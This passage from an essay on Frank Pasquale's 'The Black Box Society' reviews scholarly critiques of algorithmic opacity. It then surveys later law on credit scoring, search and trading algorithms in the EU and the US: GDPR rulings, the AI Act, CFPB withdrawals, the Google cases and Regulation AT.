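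Anupam Chander, a law professor at the University of California, Davis, goes further in *The Racist Algorithm?* (2017). He argues that the black box metaphor directs attention to the wrong place, because it suggests that someone has hidden a bad rule inside the system and that opening it would reveal the discrimination. He thinks the data are a more likely source. He imagines a college that uses an algorithm to choose applicants who will do well in the job market. If employers favor white graduates, the algorithm may learn to favor zip codes and high schools that are mostly white. Nobody programmed it to consider race, and its code would not mention race, so publishing the code could even help the college defend itself.

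Removing race from the data does not solve this, because other data can reveal a person's race. Chander cites a study in which researchers used people's Facebook "likes" to correctly distinguish African Americans from white Americans in 95 percent of cases. He therefore wants to see the inputs and results and ask whether a group is doing worse than its relevant characteristics would predict. If so, the company should redesign the system with race or sex in mind, which he calls "algorithmic affirmative action". One company did something like this when it left applicants' home addresses out of its hiring algorithm because neighborhoods differ in racial composition. Companies may hesitate to collect the data needed for such checks, for fear that a court will treat it as evidence of intent to discriminate. Chander thinks the law should count these efforts in their favor.

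Chander is right that outcomes are the best place to look for discrimination, and Sweeney's study of arrest ads shows how much an outsider can learn from them. But Sweeney could see the ads by typing names into a search box, whereas an outsider cannot see a lender's rejected applications unless somebody makes the lender disclose them. Her results also did not establish the cause, and the remedy depends on it. Chander and Pasquale disagree mostly about what to open to scrutiny first, since Chander acknowledges that Pasquale is more nuanced than the black box metaphor and that the book also calls for letting people review and correct the data about them.

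### Does the metaphor join unlike things?

In a 2016 review, Alan Rubel of the University of Wisconsin-Madison asked what the black box metaphor contributed. He doubted that the three sectors had much in common apart from being obscure, because their secrecy has different causes and matters for different reasons. It matters in hiring partly because workers have little bargaining power, in search because Google dominates the market, and in finance because the sector is so large and lightly regulated.

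He also asked why transparency is valuable. One possible reason is that people who understand their scores may be able to improve them. If that prediction is wrong, stricter regulation might help them more than disclosure. The other is respect, because a secret formula should not govern anyone's life. In that case, people deserve an explanation even if they can do nothing with it.

This distinction exposes a tension in Pasquale's remedies. Qualified transparency serves the practical aim well, since an expert can find and stop an abuse without telling the public how the system works. It does much less for respect, because the person affected still has to take the expert's word. The notice and audit trails that Pasquale proposed with Citron come closer to meeting that second aim. Pasquale needs both aims but does not say which should prevail when they conflict. Rubel's doubt about the metaphor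 is strongest for finance, where rating agencies had shared their models with the banks. Credit scoring and search have more in common, because trade-secret law protects the formulas in both, and the people they rank can rarely avoid them.

### Systems that their makers do not understand

In *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016), Jenna Burrell, a sociologist then at the University of California, Berkeley, distinguished three kinds of opacity: companies keep secrets, most people cannot read code, and some machine-learning systems are hard for anyone to interpret. A disclosure order can deal with the secrecy, and experts or education can help with the code, but neither makes it easy to interpret a model with thousands or millions of numerical weights set by training. By 2026 researchers could identify many of the concepts represented inside large models but could not fully explain most individual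 answers.

The book's idea of opacity covers only what somebody could remedy, so it partly leaves out models that nobody can interpret. In a February 2016 blog post, *Bittersweet Mysteries of Machine Learning*, Pasquale argued that regulators could still control what goes into such a model, where companies may use it and what comes out. However complex a credit score is, people can understand a list of the data sets behind it and object if health records are among them. A government could withhold some licenses or privileges from a bank that cannot explain how it decided on a loan. Pasquale mentions the online lender Affirm, whose chief executive said of one loan, "I wouldn't know. Our math model says [the borrower's] OK." A government could also forbid results that unjustifiably harm particular groups.

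The main advantage of these measures is that they would work even if interpretability research made no further progress. But controlling inputs is less effective than it looks, as Pasquale partly concedes, because a model without health records may still infer illness from shopping data. The rule about explanations is also strict, and could keep a more accurate model out of lending if nobody can explain its reasoning in words.

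In *Transparency and Algorithmic Governance*, Coglianese and Lehr (2019) reach a more permissive conclusion about American government agencies. They distinguish "fishbowl transparency", which lets the public see what officials are doing, from "reasoned transparency", which requires officials to justify it. They argue that an agency can usually meet the legal duty to give reasons by explaining an algorithm's purpose, design and basic functioning. Such an explanation may satisfy a court, but it would not tell an applicant why the agency had refused a benefit. Pasquale's standard for banks is closer to what that applicant would want.

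The emphasis on explanation also has a political risk. Busuioc, Curtin and Almada, who study European law and public governance, argue that the debate about explaining black-box models has changed what people mean by transparency. If the problem is that nobody can understand the model, access to documents seems pointless, and companies can keep their commercial secrets with less resistance. Burrell's distinction helps prevent this, because a company that cannot explain every answer may still be able to disclose its training data, error rates and test results.

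### Seeing and governing

Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford objected more broadly in *Seeing without Knowing* (2018) that people can see inside a system without understanding it, and that neither seeing nor understanding gives them the power to change it. If people can see an abuse but nobody can punish it, transparency may only make them more cynical. A company can also obscure important information by disclosing too much.

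boundary 2's *The Human Condition and The Black Box Society* finds traces of the same faith in transparency in Pasquale's one-way mirror. The reviewer doubts that a mass of data makes sense on its own to whoever has enough of it. AIG, which misjudged its own contracts, is a good example. The mirror is therefore misleading if it suggests that the people behind it always see clearly, though they may have power over others even when they are wrong.

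Pasquale had anticipated much of this objection. He called transparency an interim step toward intelligibility, and his remedies include limits, penalties and public services as well as disclosure. The objection is stronger against a law that requires only disclosure.

### Proving that a rule is the same for everyone

Joshua Kroll and colleagues proposed a technical alternative in *Accountable Algorithms* (2017). They argued that disclosing source code is neither necessary nor sufficient for accountability, because readers may not be able to tell what the code will do or whether a company used it. Cryptography can help check whether the company used the disclosed code.

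Suppose a lender has a secret scoring rule. Before it considers any applications, it publishes a short code computed from the rule and a random key. This code is called a cryptographic commitment. Nobody can feasibly work out the rule from the code, and the lender cannot later find a different rule that matches it.

The lender then attaches a zero-knowledge proof to each decision. Such a proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing why. In a common illustration, someone wants to convince a color-blind friend that a red ball and a green ball are different, though they look identical to the friend. The friend hides the balls, either swaps them or leaves them in place, and asks whether they were swapped. Someone who couldn't tell them apart would guess right half the time, but would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of doing so 20 times in a row. After 20 correct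 answers, the friend can be confident that the balls differ, without learning which is red.

The lender proves to each applicant that the rule in the locked box, applied to the applicant's data, produces the decision they received. Each applicant can check the proof against the same published code. If all the proofs are valid, the lender used one rule for everyone, even though nobody outside the lender has seen it.

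The method does not show that the rule is fair, since a lender could apply a discriminatory rule consistently and every proof would pass. But the method could prove some other facts about a rule, such as that "time since last job" counts for no more than 15 percent of a simple score. It would also make Pasquale's reading room more reliable, because experts could check that the formula a company showed them was the one it had used. Search would be harder, since the rules and the web change constantly, and proofs about very large models take a lot of computing power.

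### Pasquale's later position and the new work on secrecy

By 2019 Pasquale was putting more weight on whether some systems should exist at all. His essay *The Second Wave of Algorithmic Accountability* distinguished a first wave of researchers, who tried to improve existing systems, from a second, who asked whether anyone should use them and who should govern them. In his example of facial recognition, the first group found that it often failed on the faces of minorities and wanted to make it more accurate. The second pointed out that greater accuracy might only make it more effective for surveillance. This position goes beyond qualified transparency, but it develops the book's suggestion that some transactions are too complex to allow.

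The journal *Big Data & Society* published a special issue on the book in 2020, which Pasquale introduced with the media scholar Benedetta Brevini. Jonathan Obar argued there that opening black boxes to individuals would be futile unless they had help, because nobody has time to study how every company uses their data. His argument is a good reason to keep Pasquale's experts even when a company has no secret worth protecting.

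*Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2026) revisits the question of when a company deserves secrecy. It starts from the familiar economic idea that someone acting on behalf of others may serve himself when they cannot watch him. Cofone and Strandburg argue that worries about gaming and trade secrets can hide this kind of self-interest. Their test for disclosure depends on the accuracy of an algorithm's proxies (the things it measures in place of what really matters) and on the pattern of its errors.

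An employer who wants reliable workers might use an unbroken employment history as a proxy for reliability. That information is cheap to collect, but the rule also rejects reliable people who left work to care for a parent. Those applicants are harmed most by the error, so the employer has little reason to look for a better measure. If the employer then says that applicants would cheat if they knew the rule, the secrecy may be protecting a cheap measure more than an accurate one. Asking which kind of measure the secrecy protects is more precise than asking whether a formula is a trade secret, and it gives regulators a reason to treat two equally secret formulas differently. But the employer holds most of the evidence about its errors, so somebody would have to inspect the system before deciding how much of it the public should see.

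## What the law has required since 2015

### Stronger protection for trade secrets

In 2016, the year after the book came out, companies gained stronger rights over their secrets in both the US and the EU. The Defend Trade Secrets Act, which President Obama signed in May, let them sue over stolen secrets in US federal court. Before that, they had relied mostly on state law. The act also lets judges, in extreme cases, order the seizure of stolen material before hearing from the other side. The EU's Trade Secrets Directive followed in June and gave member states two years to bring their national laws up to a common minimum.

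Neither law stops a regulator from inspecting a secret. The American law exempts the otherwise lawful work of government bodies and protects an employee who reveals a secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of the law. The EU directive lets people take apart a lawfully acquired product to see how it works, but this is little help with a credit score, because the formula stays on the company's computers. The directive's preamble also says it should not affect people's right to see their own personal data, so European courts had to decide what happens when a secret formula has processed that data.

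### Credit scores in Europe

The EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), has applied since May 2018. It generally forbids companies to let a computer alone make a decision that significantly affects someone, unless the decision is necessary for a contract, authorized by law or based on explicit consent. A person subject to such a decision can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved".

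Credit bureaus could easily answer that they only calculated a score and the bank made the decision. The bank did not know how the bureau had calculated the score, so a rejected applicant could not get an explanation from either. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) addressed this gap in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau. SCHUFA had told a rejected loan applicant the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret.

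The dispute was over whether a score is itself a decision. Verfassungsblog (2023) explains that the judges relied on the German court's finding that lenders draw "strongly" on the scores. According to the CJEU's press release, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023), scoring is an automated decision, and so prohibited in principle, if the bureau's clients give the score "a determining role" in granting credit. The bureau is then responsible for that decision. If a bank's staff actually weigh the score against other evidence, the ruling and the right to an explanation may not apply.

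In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the court considered what that explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman known as CK because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her as a bad risk. She complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment. The firm had told her only that it gave certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". It appealed, arguing that a trade secret protected it from having to tell her more.

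An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that this was not enough. CK then asked the City of Vienna to enforce the judgment, and the city refused on the ground that the firm had done its duty, although it had told her nothing new since the ruling. She went to court again. This time the judge appointed an expert, who thought the firm had to give her at least four things:

- the personal data it had used, such as her date of birth, address and sex;
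- the mathematical formula;
- the value it had assigned to her for each factor;
- the ranges within which different data received the same value.

The expert also wanted the firm to list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after CK's score, so that CK could check the firm's account. She had reason to check it, because the information the firm had given her showed very good credit, while the phone company had received an assessment that she could not be trusted to pay €10 a month.

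The CJEU required less disclosure than the expert had proposed but much more than the firm had offered CK. A company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to a person's data in a form that the person can understand, and it cannot refuse because the calculation is complicated. Handing over a formula is not enough, because most people could not understand it. The judges suggested that a company could tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. As a hypothetical example, CK might learn that she would have passed if she had lived at her address for three years instead of one. If the assessment the firm actually used differed from the one it showed her, it also had to explain the difference.

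Under the CJEU's ruling, a company that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the two sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. The CJEU also held that the GDPR does not allow a blanket rule like Austria's, which generally denied people access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. It left the outcome of CK's case to the court in Vienna.

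This is close to Pasquale's qualified transparency, since an official examines the secret in confidence. It also gives something to the person affected, which his reading room for experts did not necessarily do. The suggested explanation resembles the software Citron and Pasquale wanted for trying out financial choices, though CK would get hers only after the refusal. But the procedure starts with one person's complaint, whereas Pasquale wanted continuous monitoring. CK had argued over a €10 phone contract for more than five years when the CJEU ruled, and few people would do the same. Authorities may also struggle, as Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* warns of a further burden on them.

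Lawyers also disagree about the suggested form of explanation. *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*, a commentary from the Swiss banking-law center CDBF, calls it a good method. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, argues that technical explanations often give consumers nothing they can use, and that a lender should also have to justify its decision legally. In one of his examples, an applicant is told that they would have got the loan at 50 or younger. The applicant cannot become younger, but could use the explanation as evidence of age discrimination. The example supports both views, because the applicant needs the technical explanation to know that the lender has something to justify.

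### The AI Act and the new credit rules

The EU's AI Act adds the regular supervision that the GDPR cases lack. It treats software that evaluates people's creditworthiness as "high-risk". Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* notes an exception for systems that detect financial fraud. Developers of high-risk systems will have to document them, check the quality of their data and build them to keep automatic logs, a kind of audit trail.

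Supervisors will see much more than the public. According to the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 74*, developers must give them full access to the documentation and to the data used to train and test the system. Supervisors can get the source code only if they need it to judge whether the system meets the law's requirements, and if tests based on the data and documents have proved insufficient. They must keep whatever they obtain confidential. For a bank's system, the supervisor is normally the authority that already oversees the bank. It should therefore know the business, but it may be more used to dealing with the bank than with the bank's customers.

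These rules were due to start on August 2, 2026, but an amending law postponed them. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* (2026) dates that law to July 24, nine days before the deadline. The rules for credit scoring now start on December 2, 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. One reason for the delay was that the European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that companies were supposed to follow.

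The AI Act also contains a right to an explanation, but Górski points out that it applies only where other EU law does not already provide one. For consumer loans, he looks instead to the Consumer Credit Directive of 2023, which member states had to apply from November 20, 2026. It entitles borrowers to a clear explanation of an automated credit assessment, including its logic and risks. Lenders must also rely on relevant financial information, and may not use health data or take information from social networks. Pasquale recommended this sort of limit on inputs.

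### Credit scores and data brokers in the United States

American regulators moved in the same direction for a few years and then reversed. In a circular on complex models, *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which Congress created after the financial crisis, said that lenders may not use an algorithm if it prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons for a refusal, as the law already required. In a press release, CFPB (2022) added that lenders could not excuse a violation by blaming the technology they had chosen.

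The circular was about models that lenders might not understand, and it came close to Pasquale's view that a bank unable to explain its decisions should lose some privileges. A second circular, in 2023, dealt with the reason codes. Lenders could not pick the nearest phrase from the government's sample form if that phrase did not describe the real reason. For example, if a lender cut someone's credit because of where they shopped, "purchasing history" was probably too vague.

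The CFPB withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025, along with 65 other guidance documents. It gave three reasons in its Federal Register notice (2025): it wanted to issue guidance only when that reduced the burden on companies, it was cutting back its enforcement, and nobody had a strong enough claim to rely on guidance that was generally not binding. It added that the withdrawal is "not necessarily final". Both circulars remain on the CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* list.

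The legal duty did not change. *Federal Agency Interpretation*, from the consumer-law group NCLC, points out that the notice contains no objection to the content of the documents. A lender that cannot give accurate reasons is therefore still breaking the law, and a borrower can still sue. But Citron and Pasquale had found few such lawsuits, so losing a regulator willing to enforce the law matters more than losing the circulars.

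Two of the other withdrawn documents relate directly to the book's chapter on reputation. One had directed credit bureaus and background-check companies to reveal their sources when a person asked. The other had applied the Fair Credit Reporting Act to secret scores that employers buy about workers.

The CFPB also dropped its most ambitious plan for data brokers. In December 2024 it had proposed to treat many of them as consumer reporting agencies, which would have brought them under the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, as The Hill's *CFPB withdraws proposed rule cracking down on data brokers* (2025) explains. People could then have inspected and disputed what brokers held about them, and brokers could have sold it only for certain purposes. The agency's acting director, Russell Vought, called the rule "not necessary or appropriate at this time" and said it did not fit the agency's current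 reading of the law. The official withdrawal, the CFPB's *Protecting Americans From Harmful Data Broker Practices (Regulation V)* (2025), appeared on May 15 and left most brokers outside the Act, as they had been when Pasquale wrote the book.

### Search: the Google Shopping case

In June 2017 the European Commission ruled on the complaint by Foundem and other shopping sites, fining Google €2.42 billion for giving its own price-comparison service an illegal advantage. The fine equaled about nine days of revenue for Google's parent company, compared with four hours for the American privacy fine that Pasquale had mocked.

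The Commission examined evidence that Foundem could not see, including about 1.7 billion searches. It found that Google put its own service at or near the top of the page, while even the highest-ranked rival appeared on average only on page four. Google used algorithms to demote comparison sites but did not apply them to its own. The Commission also showed that position affected clicks. The first result on page two got about 1 percent of clicks, and moving a result from first place to third halved its clicks even though it was no less relevant.

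The Commission did not object to Google demoting thin comparison sites as poor results, provided Google held its own service to the same standard. Google could therefore break the law by exempting itself from a rule against spam, even if it had made the rule in good faith.

Google lost its last appeal in September 2024, about 15 years after Foundem had complained. The CJEU said that Google had broken the law by favoring its own products in the circumstances of this market, but that a dominant company does not always break the law by doing this. Each new case would therefore have needed its own long investigation. By then, the EU had written a general rule against this into the Digital Markets Act, which has bound Google and a few other large companies since March 2024.

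### Search: new duties in Europe

The Digital Markets Act forbids Google from favoring its own services in crawling, indexing and ranking. It also requires Google to offer competing search engines its data on what people search for, see and click, on fair terms and with personal data anonymized. Fines can reach 10 percent of a company's worldwide revenue. In March 2025 the Commission told Google of its preliminary view that Google Search still favored the company's own services, such as shopping and hotel booking. In November 2025 it opened another investigation, into whether a Google anti-spam policy was unfairly demoting news publishers. In January 2026 it began to specify how Google must share its search data.

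Its companion law, the Digital Services Act, focuses more on scrutiny. The largest platforms and search engines must undergo independent audits every year, and the Commission can ask them to explain how their algorithms work. They must also offer users at least one version of their recommendations that does not rely on profiling. Since October 2025, researchers approved by a national regulator have been able to request internal data to study risks to society. A company can object that the data contain trade secrets, but it must propose another way to provide what the researchers need, and the regulator decides.

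Much of this resembles the oversight by "independent reviewers" that Pasquale described. In 2011, anyone who doubted Twitter's explanation of its trending list could at least count posts. Obstructing researchers' access to that kind of public data is now an offense under European law, and it was part of the reason for the first fine under the act, €120 million against X (formerly Twitter) in December 2025.

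### Search: the American case and the 2024 leak

The US Justice Department sued Google in 2020, mainly over its payments to companies such as Apple to make it the default search engine. In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly. The case did little for websites that disliked their rankings. Before the trial, Mehta had rejected a claim by a group of states that Google harmed competition by making specialized search sites less visible, because the states had not shown enough evidence of harm.

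His September 2025 remedies banned exclusive contracts but did not break up Google or stop it from paying for default placement. Google must share part of its search index and some data about users' behavior with qualified competitors, overseen by a committee of technical experts. This disclosure is also limited, and its purpose is to help rivals build better search engines. It does not tell website owners why they lost a ranking. Google appealed in January 2026, and the government appealed the next month.

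The trial also made some of Google's methods public. A Google executive testified that a system called Navboost used about 13 months of data on users' clicks to help rank pages. In the spring of 2024, Google accidentally published more than 2,500 pages of internal documentation. Rand Fishkin and Mike King, who advise companies on search, drew attention to the documents in May, and Google confirmed they were genuine.

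The documents described more than 14,000 kinds of data that Google's systems could store. Some seemed to contradict what Google's representatives had told website owners for years. For instance, the company had denied scoring the authority of whole websites, but one entry was called "siteAuthority". Other entries recorded good and bad clicks, data from the Chrome browser, and whether a site was an approved source about elections or COVID-19.

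The leak did not reveal Google's ranking formula, because it gave no weights and, as Google warned, an entry might have been old, experimental or unrelated to ranking. Website owners were roughly in the position of borrowers who know which factors affect their credit score but not how much each one counts. Still, the documents gave outsiders a reason to doubt Google's public explanations. Outsiders learned this through an accident and an antitrust trial, not because any American law required Google to disclose it.

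### Finance: trading firms' source code

Regulation AT was the clearest test in finance of Pasquale's idea of letting officials inspect secret algorithms. The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures markets, proposed it in November 2015 to reduce the risk that automated trading would disrupt those markets. Trading firms would have had to test their programs, limit the orders they could send, and keep their source code and a history of changes to it. Officials from the CFTC and the Justice Department could have inspected the code on request, without a subpoena.

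The firms objected most strongly to this last part. A trading program contains a firm's strategy, so a competitor who stole it could copy the strategy or trade against it. The firms also wanted the CFTC to keep using subpoenas, which a company can challenge in court. In 2016 the CFTC offered a compromise that required its commissioners to approve each demand for code, but the firms and one commissioner, J. Christopher Giancarlo, thought this still gave the government too much power.

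Their fear of leaks was reasonable, because confidential inspection depends on inspectors keeping the secret. In 2017 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, admitted that hackers had broken into its system for company filings. Their objection to inspection without a subpoena is weaker, because *Monsanto* lets a legislature make disclosure a condition of a license and many of these firms needed to register anyway. No court ruled on the point. Under new leadership, the CFTC withdrew the proposal in June 2020 and later adopted broad principles that make exchanges responsible for controlling the risks of electronic trading. Its officials can still seek source code with a subpoena.

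The SEC chose to record what traders did rather than how their programs decided to do it. After the "flash crash" of May 2010, when US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes, it ordered the exchanges to build a consolidated audit trail. The system tracks every order for American stocks and options from placement to execution or cancellation, and takes in hundreds of billions of records a day. An investigator can use it to find a trader who repeatedly places large orders and cancels them to move the price. The orders themselves harm the market, though the code might help to show whether the trader intended this.

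The trail does not cover the mortgage securities at the center of the book's chapter on finance. It also created a version of the problem that the book attributes to companies, because the government could see ordinary investors' trades while investors could see little of what the government did with the records. In February 2025 the SEC stopped requiring brokers to report the names, addresses and birth years of individual American investors to the trail, though officials can ask the broker who is behind an order.

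The audit trail's costs are also in dispute. In July 2025 a federal appeals court struck down its funding plan because the SEC had not properly justified letting the exchanges pass their entire share of the costs on to brokers. The SEC then relaxed some of the technical requirements to save money, and its chairman, Paul Atkins, ordered a review of the whole system.
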